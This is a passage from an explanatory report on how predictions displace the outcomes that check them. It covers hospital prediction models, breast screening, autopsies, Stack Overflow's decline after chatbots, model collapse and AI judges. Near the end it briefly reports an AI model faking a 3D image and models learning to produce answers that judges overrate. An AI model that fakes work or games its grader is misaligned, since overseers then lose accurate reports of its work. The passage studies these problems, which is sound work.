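In the second year, treatment would have prevented 200 complications for every 1,000 such patients. Training on all past years would not fix this, just as it did not fix the earlier model that alternated between 0 and 1. The predicted risk would stay near 30 percent, which is wrong for both treated and untreated patients.

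In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) warn that the better a model and the treatment it prompts are at preventing illness, the faster the model appears to go out of date. They argue that refitting the model is not always the right response.

The main estimate of how large the problem could be comes from Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*. They used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate doctors acting on a model's predictions, varying how often the doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. They set each model to flag 90 percent of the patients who would have the outcome, then measured its *specificity*, the share of other patients it correctly did not flag.

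- After one round of retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9 to 39 percent of specificity.
- A new model for death lost 8 to 15 percent if its developers built it after the hospital had begun using a model for kidney injury. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the first model had altered the second one's training data.
- When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent.

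If specificity fell from 80 to 60 percent, false alarms among 900 patients who would survive would rise from 180 to 360.

The ranges are wide because much depends on the doctors and the treatment. Vaid and colleagues point out that a hospital rarely knows either in advance. They found no updating method that worked in every scenario and suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model has been used. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends tracking every patient affected by a prediction.

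Such records would let a developer predict each patient's risk with and without treatment. In the example, the model would predict 20 percent with treatment and 40 percent without, and its warning would not weaken. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach, which statisticians call *prediction under intervention*. But it requires data on similar patients who were not treated. If the hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 30 percent, it has no such patients for comparison, and the developer has to rely on a trial or on records from before the model was used. Those older records become less relevant as medicine changes.

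### Hospital data where retraining helped

Retraining often works well when nobody has acted on the model's predictions. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) replayed several years of real records to see how well a model could forecast which children the hospital would admit. Between 2019 and 2024, the AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.799 for a fixed model, but only from 0.851 to 0.838 for one retrained weekly. In 2024, the average error in forecasting daily bed needs was 10.6 beds for the fixed model and 1.8 for the retrained one.

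*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) found a smaller benefit in a similar six-year replay. Retraining twice a year raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

These results don't contradict Vaid and colleagues. The hospitals recorded whether each patient was admitted, and the replayed predictions could not have changed that. The replays therefore show that ordinary drift occurs and that a model can perform worse if it isn't retrained, but they cannot show what happens once staff begin to follow the predictions.

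There is less evidence from models in live use. *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* (2023) describes two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one for readmission and one for suicidal behaviour. Researchers compared observed with expected outcomes and found that both models had drifted, in different patterns. Such a comparison cannot by itself distinguish successful prevention from a change in the patients. Vaid and colleagues' figures are therefore still estimates of what could happen, and the size of the effect in working hospitals is still unclear.

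### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A prediction can also lead doctors to withhold treatment, and the model may then look more accurate because patients did worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital reserves the treatment for those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, but their tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

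Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy doesn't improve survival in the first group, but it raises six-month survival in the second from 30 to 50 percent.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing treated | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

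The new policy causes 20 additional deaths within six months, and the model's AUC goes up because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would consider the model a success.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC signals harm. Their results cover a simple setting with two kinds of patient, where doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody.

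| Before the model | With the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | Treat patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone treated | Treat patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Treat patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Treat patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

In the first row, a treatment that works brings high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's, so the model distinguishes these patients less accurately. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some models already in use have tested poorly, such as a widely used sepsis model in a 2021 study.

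They also examine *calibration*, which means, for example, that 40 percent of the patients given a 40 percent risk have the outcome. They prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or the change had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which is too strong, because a model that leads doctors to stop an ineffective treatment can spare patients its side effects without changing survival. But the theorem shows that stable calibration is a poor goal for a model meant to prevent illness.

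In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal a problem, because the model predicted 50 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30 percent survived. But if the developer then retrained the model, it would predict 30 percent, and its predictions would no longer contain evidence that these patients could do better.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe how withholding a treatment because of a model's prediction could reinforce that prediction over many years. Their example is ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance is above 10 percent, so these patients don't get it, and they die. The next model,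 trained on records from 2020 to 2025, predicts that they have no chance of survival. ECMO might have improved in the meantime, but the hospital's records wouldn't show whether it now helps these patients, because none of them received it.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that a prediction has influenced. This would slow the decline in the example, but it would not provide evidence about modern ECMO. Getting that evidence would require some doctors to treat these patients despite the poor prediction.

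### Breast screening, where missed cancers surface later

Breast screening is easier to check because a missed cancer usually keeps growing. Many women whose cancer is missed at screening later notice a symptom and see a doctor, whatever the software or the radiologist concluded. A cancer diagnosed between a normal screen and the next one is called an *interval cancer*.

MASAI, in Sweden, is the largest completed trial of AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked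 suspicious areas. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

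The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent. It succeeded, because the rate ratio was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12 percent reduction in later diagnoses, but the difference was only 11 cancers and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.41). The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues report those figures only descriptively.

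The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to the women screened. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by 11. Some of the remaining 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening round. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those would raise the measured sensitivity without helping the women. Later rounds should help to show how many cancers were of this second kind.

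The trial also shows how long it can take to get good labels. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the interim analysis of 80,033 women could compare detection rates, which were 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Measuring interval cancers required another two years of follow-up.

Data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, can be worth waiting for. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared two versions of a program on Norwegian mammograms, including the version that MASAI used. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. But it gave that score to only 44.5 percent of interval cancers, compared with 45.0 percent for the older version. Judged only by the cancers that radiologists had already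 found, the update would have looked like a clear improvement, even though it did not help with the ones they had missed.

Some interval cancers appear only after the screen, so not all of them are errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and the radiologists found visible signs in 37 (31 percent). Even so, a rise in the number of interval cancers would be a sign to a screening programme that something had gone wrong.

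CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began a larger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years. At the Swedish rates, they would have more than 1,000 interval cancers within two years of screening, compared with 175 in MASAI, so the trial could detect much smaller differences.

### The decline of the hospital autopsy

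Many missed diagnoses never come to light this way. If a patient dies of an unrecognized blood clot, the death certificate may list pneumonia, and nothing will correct it unless someone performs an autopsy. Hospitals that stop doing autopsies miss these errors and also lose the pathologists and routines needed to find them.

| Deaths | Period | Share with an autopsy |
|---|---|---|
| In American hospitals | Late 1940s | About 50% |
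| In American hospitals | About 2000 | About 5% |
| All American deaths | 1972 | 19.3% |
| All American deaths | 2007 | 8.5% |
| In British hospitals, with the family's consent | 2013 | 0.7% |

The National Center for Health Statistics figures for all American deaths include autopsies done to investigate violent and suspicious deaths, and those autopsies did not decline in the same way. The decline was mainly in autopsies of people who died of disease.

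*Changes in Rates of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time* (Shojania et al., 2003) reviewed 53 sets of autopsies from four decades. In the median set, 23.5 percent of autopsies revealed a major error, meaning a missed diagnosis involved in the patient's death, and 9 percent revealed a major error that had probably affected whether the patient survived. After adjustment for the kinds of patients, the country and the autopsy rate, major errors fell by about 19 percent per decade, and those that had probably affected survival fell by about 33 percent.

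Doctors tend to request autopsies for puzzling deaths, so the rate of diagnostic errors is higher among autopsied patients than among all patients who die. Shojania and colleagues estimated that a modern American hospital would find major errors in 24.4 percent of its autopsies if it examined 5 percent of deaths, but in only 8.4 percent if it examined every death. Among 1,000 deaths, there would be 84 major errors, and the hospital would find about 12 of them by performing 50 autopsies. It would miss about six errors in seven, even though doctors are fairly good at choosing which deaths to examine.

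### Did confidence in imaging cause the decline?

One explanation for the decline in autopsies is that doctors came to trust scans and saw no need to check their diagnoses. They would then have deferred to CT scans in the way that people defer to a predictive model. The timing only partly supports this explanation. American autopsy rates continued to fall as CT scanning spread, but they were already falling before scanners reached hospitals in the 1970s.

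At about the same time, around 1970, the body that accredits American hospitals dropped its standard that they perform autopsies on at least 20 percent of deaths, or 25 percent in teaching hospitals. Hospitals then had less reason to pay for a procedure that insurers generally do not reimburse separately. But the American change cannot explain why British rates fell even further. In Britain, scandals around 2000 over hospitals that had kept children's organs without their parents' knowledge put additional pressure on autopsy rates.

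Fear of lawsuits is another common explanation. Bove and Iery (2002), in *The Role of the Autopsy in Medical Malpractice Cases*, examined 99 American court cases and found no significant link between a diagnostic error at autopsy and a finding of negligence. Doctors usually won even when the autopsy revealed a treatable condition they had missed. The fear may still have discouraged autopsies, since doctors act on what they expect rather than on court statistics.

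If doctors performed fewer autopsies because they trusted imaging, that trust was at first misplaced. Goldman and colleagues (1983), in *The Value of the Autopsy in Three Medical Eras*, compared 100 autopsies from each of 1960, 1970 and 1980 at one Boston teaching hospital. In each period, about 10 percent revealed a missed diagnosis that, if made in time, might have changed the patient's treatment and prolonged their life. The arrival of ultrasound and CT had not reduced that share.

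Confidence in imaging therefore probably contributed to the decline but did not start it. The end of the accreditation standard matters most for hospitals now adopting predictive models. The standard required hospitals to perform autopsies on some patients even when doctors felt sure of the diagnosis. After it ended, each autopsy needed its own justification, which doctors rarely have when they are confident.

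### Withholding an alert from a random few

A hospital can recover some of the missing outcomes by calculating a prediction for every patient but hiding a small random share of the alerts from doctors. The doctors still examine and treat those patients as usual, so the hospital can see what happens without the alert.

Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients who have a 40 percent risk of a complication under ordinary care, and an alert leads to treatment that halves the risk. If the hospital hides the alerts for 50 of these patients, it can expect about 20 complications among them, compared with 10 if doctors had seen the alerts. The hospital would be accepting about 10 additional complications to keep the model accurate for later patients.

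Withholding an alert is hard to justify once a hospital knows that the alert works, because the hospital would be keeping information about a patient from the patient's own doctor. The case for withholding is much stronger before then, because alerts can also do harm. Wilson and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury, in six American hospitals, to have an alert shown to their doctors or not. The alerts did not improve outcomes overall. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 percent of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6 percent in the other group. The reason is unclear, but a hospital that had switched on the alerts for everyone could not have detected the difference, because it would have had no comparison group.

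Another risk of hiding individual alerts is that a doctor who is used to the system may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe, which would leave the patient worse off than if the hospital had no model. Staff should therefore know that the system hides some alerts. Alternatively, the hospital can randomize whole wards, so that doctors on some wards have no alerts to rely on. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this kind of cluster-randomized trial the best test of whether a model helps patients. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour it but warn that it can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A hospital that plans to introduce a model everywhere can reduce the ethical concerns by choosing at random which wards get it first.

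After a successful trial, the hospital could withhold alerts only for patients just above the cutoff, where the benefit of treatment is least certain, and always show alerts for those in immediate danger. Stripe similarly lets through more payments near its fraud cutoff. The hospital would learn little about the highest-risk patients, so it would have to estimate their untreated risk from older data.

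### Testing a random few, and asking for consent

To check predictions of low risk, the hospital needs to run additional tests rather than hide alerts. Random testing is easiest to justify when the test is cheap and safe. A random blood test is much easier to justify than a random heart catheterization, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart. But even a safe test can lead to harm through false positives. If 5 in 1,000 low-risk patients have a disease, and the test catches 90 percent of cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people, testing all 1,000 would find four or five cases and raise about 50 false alarms. Some of those 50 people would then have further tests that carry real risks.

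Hospitals can sometimes test leftover blood that was taken for other purposes. From 1990, Britain measured the spread of HIV by testing such samples without names. This gave an estimate for everyone who had blood taken, including people whom no doctor suspected of having the virus. But because the samples had no names, nobody could tell people who tested positive that they needed treatment. That became harder to defend as treatment improved.

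Asking patients to consent to random testing can bias the data, because those who agree may be healthier or more trusting than those who refuse. The hospital can compare the features of the two groups, but not the results of tests that were never done. Asking permission to hide an alert is harder, because telling a patient about the specific alert would reveal the information that the trial withholds. Hospitals could instead ask for general permission on admission, or let patients opt out after a clear notice. An ethics committee can sometimes waive individual consent when the added risk is minimal, but hiding an alert that is known to save lives would not meet that condition.

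An autopsy cannot harm the patient, so it avoids most of these problems, although it costs money and usually requires the family's agreement. A hospital that can afford 50 autopsies per 1,000 deaths can expect to find about 12 major errors if doctors choose the cases, by Shojania and colleagues' estimate. Choosing cases at random should uncover only about four, but it would give the hospital a fair estimate of how often its diagnoses are wrong, including in deaths where doctors and software were both confident. The hospital could also choose some of the 50 cases each way.

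Families may find scans after death more acceptable than an autopsy, and scans can help when families refuse one. Roberts and colleagues (2012) compared the two methods in 182 British deaths and found that the cause of death according to CT differed in a major way from the autopsy finding in 32 percent of cases, so scans are not yet a full substitute. A hospital that used only scans to check diagnoses based on scans could repeat some of the same mistakes.

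## Public question-and-answer sites after chatbots

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, lost nearly all of its new questions within four years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a much faster decline than the autopsy's, which took decades. The person who asked a question can accept one answer, and readers can vote on answers and correct them. These judgements serve as labels for whether an answer worked, and AI developers used the site's text to train language models. Programmers who ask a model in private add nothing to this record.

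### From 109,000 questions a month to under 1,000

The counts below come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's database, as reported in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

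Monthly questions on Stack Overflow had fallen 47 percent from their peak by the time ChatGPT was released, and have fallen 99 percent from that lower level since. The counts leave out deleted questions and vary with the date of the search. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 3,314 for December 2025. Differences of several hundred questions make single months uncertain but hardly affect a fall of more than 100,000. The counts don't measure readership, and people can still consult an archive of about 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

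### How much of the fall is due to chatbots

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) isolates ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing it with four sites where ChatGPT was less of a substitute. Two of them, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site Segmentfault, served countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics, and early ChatGPT was poor at mathematics. The method assumes that all five sites would have followed similar trends without ChatGPT, and attributes any additional fall at Stack Overflow to ChatGPT.

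Weekly posts (questions and answers combined) fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. Relative to the other sites, the fall averaged 15 percent over the period and reached about 25 percent by the end. For questions alone, the average fall was 10 percent, which was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking.

The 25 percent estimate by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues is probably too low, because ChatGPT may also have drawn some people away from the comparison sites. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, by Burtch and co-authors, used a different method and found a similar fall of about 20 percent within 15 weeks. Neither estimate covers the much larger fall since then. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their comparison at May 2023 because capable models had become available in Russia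 and China and improved at mathematics.

Some of the decline has other causes. Weekly posts had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* points to video and programming groups that developers began joining on Discord and Telegram around 2020. Critics also blame strict moderation. PPC Land cites research in which 49 percent of 968 posts by new users met obstacles such as closure, no response or unexplained negative scores.

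Before ChatGPT, the site's weekly posts were falling by about 7,000 each year. At that pace it would still have more than 30,000 a week in 2026, so the earlier trend cannot explain most of the collapse. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that moderators went on strike and the site's policy on AI content then changed, so AI alone may not account for the later fall. But the strike began in June 2023, after the period that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied. Moderation and chatbots probably reinforced each other, because people who disliked the site now had somewhere else to ask.

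### Easy questions went first, but most hard ones went too

The loss would matter less if chatbots had taken over only basic questions, but Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little sign of this in the first six months. The proportions of posts with positive and negative scores barely changed, although votes reflect how readers received a question and are a poor guide to its difficulty. Relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by 15 percent among people with more than 100 earlier posts and by 22 percent among those with 11 to 100.

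Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to classify 54,600 Python programming questions by difficulty, after checking it against 124 questions on which four human raters agreed. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions had fallen from about a third of the total to 7 percent, while advanced ones had risen from 15 to 54 percent. The decline in basic questions was concentrated in popular topics, where models had the most training data.

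These are shares of a total that was shrinking fast. If the whole site had the same mix as Python, advanced questions fell 86 percent, from about 16,000 a month in late 2022 to about 2,200 at the end of 2025, and basic questions fell by more than 99 percent. Replying to critics, Stack Overflow emphasized that developers report asking more advanced questions and using the site to verify AI answers (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). That may be true of the people who still visit, but the site now receives far fewer advanced questions.

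The answers have changed as well. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped users by what they did in the year before ChatGPT's release. Over the following year, people who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers. People who had mainly asked questions posted more answers, but a smaller share were accepted, and their answers increasingly resembled those OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions. Some of the public record is therefore probably model output that people have copied or edited.

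The evidence on experts is mixed. Kenny Ching at the University of Auckland studied 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that users with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a smaller fall in posts among the most experienced users than among those with moderate experience. Their study covered only six months and counted posts instead of following individuals, so both findings could be correct.

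### The outcome still occurs, but in private

A programmer who runs a chatbot's code often finds out quickly whether it works. That result still exists, unlike a verdict in a settled lawsuit, but the public no longer sees it.

Suppose a new version of a software library breaks a common function for 10,000 programmers. In 2014, one of them might have asked on Stack Overflow and another might have posted a fix. The others could have found the fix, voted on it and later added a warning that it no longer worked in version 3. In 2026, most of them would ask a model separately. Kim and colleagues note that other people don't scrutinize these private exchanges, and no searchable archive preserves them.

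The public labels had faults too. An accepted answer reflects one person's judgement, and an answer can keep its votes long after it is out of date. But anyone could see and correct these mistakes, including researchers who wanted to test a model against answers people had used.

Several other sources could replace some of this evidence:

| Replacement | What it records | Who holds it | Main weakness |
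|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Follow-up questions and complaints | The company that runs the model | Silence may mean that the answer worked or that the user gave up |
| Running the code | Errors and test results | The programmer, an employer or an AI company | Tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for |
| Paid experts | Written answers and ratings | The company that pays them | Experts are expensive and see only selected questions |
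| Exchanges for AI agents | Solutions that agents share and check | The operator of the exchange | Agents may make the same mistakes |

An AI company with 10,000 conversations about a broken function could have more information about the problem than Stack Overflow ever did. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this gives the leading companies an advantage, because competitors cannot train on those conversations. Outsiders also cannot use them to check how often the model was wrong.

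Running the code is probably the best substitute, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In Stack Overflow's developer survey (2026), 48 percent of respondents said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Programmers can publish their test results, but fewer may do so. *Coding Alone?*, a study of the software platform GitHub, found that as AI-assisted work spread, people's output became less closely linked to their participation in public records, reviews and comments.

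Stack Overflow is adapting to this private market. It sells companies a system called Stack Internal, which organizes their knowledge and brings in experts when an answer needs checking. It has also launched a test version of an exchange where AI agents share and verify solutions. The exchange could restore some of the public record, though an agent's approval is weaker evidence than a person's if the agent relies on a model similar to the one that produced the solution.

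### Model collapse

If people publish less of their own writing and more model output, developers who collect new web text will train later models partly on the output of earlier ones. *Model collapse* is the loss of quality that can result when developers do this repeatedly. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

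Rare content tends to disappear first. Suppose one in 100 answers mentions an unusual fix, and each model learns from 100 answers written by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the fix is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data will then never mention it again. If many developers each ran this process for long enough, the fix would disappear in about 99 of every 100 cases and replace every other answer in the remaining one. Larger samples slow the process, but some content will always be rare enough to vanish.

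Model collapse depends on discarding the earlier data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 percent of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) avoided collapse in experiments with models of text, images and molecules by keeping all the real data and adding each model's output to it.

They also proved a limit for linear regression, assuming each round produces the same amount of data. If new output replaces the old data, the nth model's expected error is n times the first model's. If the data accumulate, it is at most

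1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error. After ten rounds, the error is ten times as large with replacement but at most 1.55 times as large with accumulation. However many rounds follow, the second figure never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the pool, so its random errors have a tenth of the effect, or a hundredth after squaring.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

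Later studies mostly agree that replacing all real data with model-generated data leads to collapse and that keeping the real data prevents the worst outcome, but it is less clear how much harm remains. Because accumulating data requires an ever larger training set, *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) also tested training each model on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) showed for a regression problem that when even 1 percent of the training data is model-generated, adding more data can stop improving the model.

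These results are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) argues that researchers use the term for several different effects, and that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions about how developers train models. Hardt's stability results, described earlier, extend to language models trained on mixtures of real and generated text.

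The quality of the generated data matters too. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2025) found that selecting outputs with a verifier can prevent the decline, even if the verifier is imperfect. Programming suits this approach because developers can discard code that fails its tests. Models have kept improving at programming even as Stack Overflow has received fewer new questions.

*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) is more pessimistic. Its economic model assumes that AI-generated data carries only 8 percent as much new information as human data, a figure derived from experiments on repeated training. When AI becomes cheaper, firms in the model at first use it for all production. The data then gets worse, which makes AI less productive, and its share of production settles at about 70 percent. The paper's survey of those experiments ends in July 2024, and the 8 percent figure is probably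 too low for code that developers have tested. The paper also considers the case where AI produces better data than people do, as when AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Greater use of AI then improves the data, which encourages still more use.

Most of this debate is about whether models will lose what people have already written. Developers can largely prevent that by keeping the old data, but answers written before 2026 contain nothing about a software library first released in 2027. A model can read the new library's documentation and run its code, and the company that operates the model can learn from users' complaints. However, other people can check the model's answers only if someone publishes what worked and what failed.

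## AI systems that grade AI systems

An AI company that can't rely on public votes can pay people to grade its model's answers, but people are slow and expensive, so many developers use another language model as an *AI judge*. The judge's grade is a prediction of the grade a careful person would give, which is the ground truth. If developers trust the judge and stop asking people, they no longer find out when it is wrong. The missing human grades are unseen outcomes rather than prevented ones, because people could still grade the answers later.

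### How a language model grades

The developer writes a prompt that contains the original task, the answer or answers to assess, a scoring guide and instructions on how to reply. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) mentions two common formats, direct scoring and pairwise comparison.

In direct scoring, the judge grades each answer separately. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then averaged the two models' scores. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Developers can turn many such choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor an ability score, a, and sets the chance that competitor 1 beats competitor 2 at

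1 / (1 + e^(a₂ − a₁))

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used comparisons among four families of models with downloadable weights to estimate abilities of 0.190 for Qwen and −0.182 for Yi. These estimates give Qwen a 59 percent chance of beating Yi.

The harm from a wrong grade depends on how developers use it:

- When they compare models, it can put the wrong model first.
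- When they filter training data, it can let a bad answer through, and the next model learns from that answer.
- When they use grades as rewards, training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

The last use is a form of performative prediction, because the judge's grades change the answers it will grade next.

### Why people stop grading

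Yang and colleagues spent $77.81, about 4 cents an answer, to have their two AI judges score 2,000 answers. They estimate that human grading would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, or $2.50 to $3.75 an answer. If a developer finds that an AI judge agrees with human graders on an early sample, paying for more human grades can look wasteful. Yang and colleagues also note that human grades become harder to keep up to date as the number of models and tasks grows.

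People can also stop grading a model on a task because the model has become good at it. The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step, which is sensible, but the test will no longer show whether a later model makes worse charts.

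### How a judge's agreement with people can expire

How often a judge agrees with people depends on which answers they grade. Suppose a judge passes every correct answer and catches 90 percent of obvious errors and 10 percent of subtle ones. The table shows its grades for 1,000 answers from an old model and 1,000 from a new one.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 700 |
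| Obvious errors | 280 | 40 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 260 |
| Answers the judge passes | 746 | 938 |
| Agreement with careful human grades | 95.4% | 76.2% |

The new model is no more accurate than the old one, but the judge passes about 94 percent of its answers, up from about 75 percent for the old model. A developer who had checked the judge only on the old model would probably believe the new one was better. If the developer then trained on the answers that passed, a quarter of the training data would be wrong.

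A company might save money by having people review only the answers the judge rejects. For the new model, reviewers would check 62 answers and confirm that all of them were wrong, but they would not see the 238 wrong answers the judge accepted. This is another case of the selective-labels problem, because only rejected answers receive human grades.

These numbers are invented, and how fast agreement declines in practice will depend on the task and how developers train the model. But subtle errors of this kind do occur. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D image that GPT-5.5 faked. A grader has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry to spot the fake, which a judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do.

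### Judges that favour their own family

Researchers have repeatedly found that AI judges favour their own answers, a tendency called *self-preference*. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, which makes self-preference hard to measure.

Awuni and colleagues studied a related bias, in which a judge favours answers from another model in the same family. Four judges, one from each family, compared the same answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the share of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

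| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Comparing only the Yi judge's own averages would have missed its bias toward Yi's answers. It gave Yi's answers 49.7 percent and the other families' answers 50.1 percent, but the other judges rated Yi's answers as much weaker.

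When Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to their statistical model, the judges' bias toward their own family's answers did not shrink. This suggests that the bias doesn't reflect real strengths that the other judges missed. Familiarity is a better explanation. Each word or word fragment in their own family's answers was, on average, about twice as predictable to the judges as in other families' answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61 percent, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the bias.

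The difference averaged 6.7 points across the four families. That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard. The study used compressed versions of models from 2024, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current judges.

More capable models still seem to favor their own answers. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality, one of which the model had written. They measured how often each model chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons between other models' answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. Asking the models to compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average.

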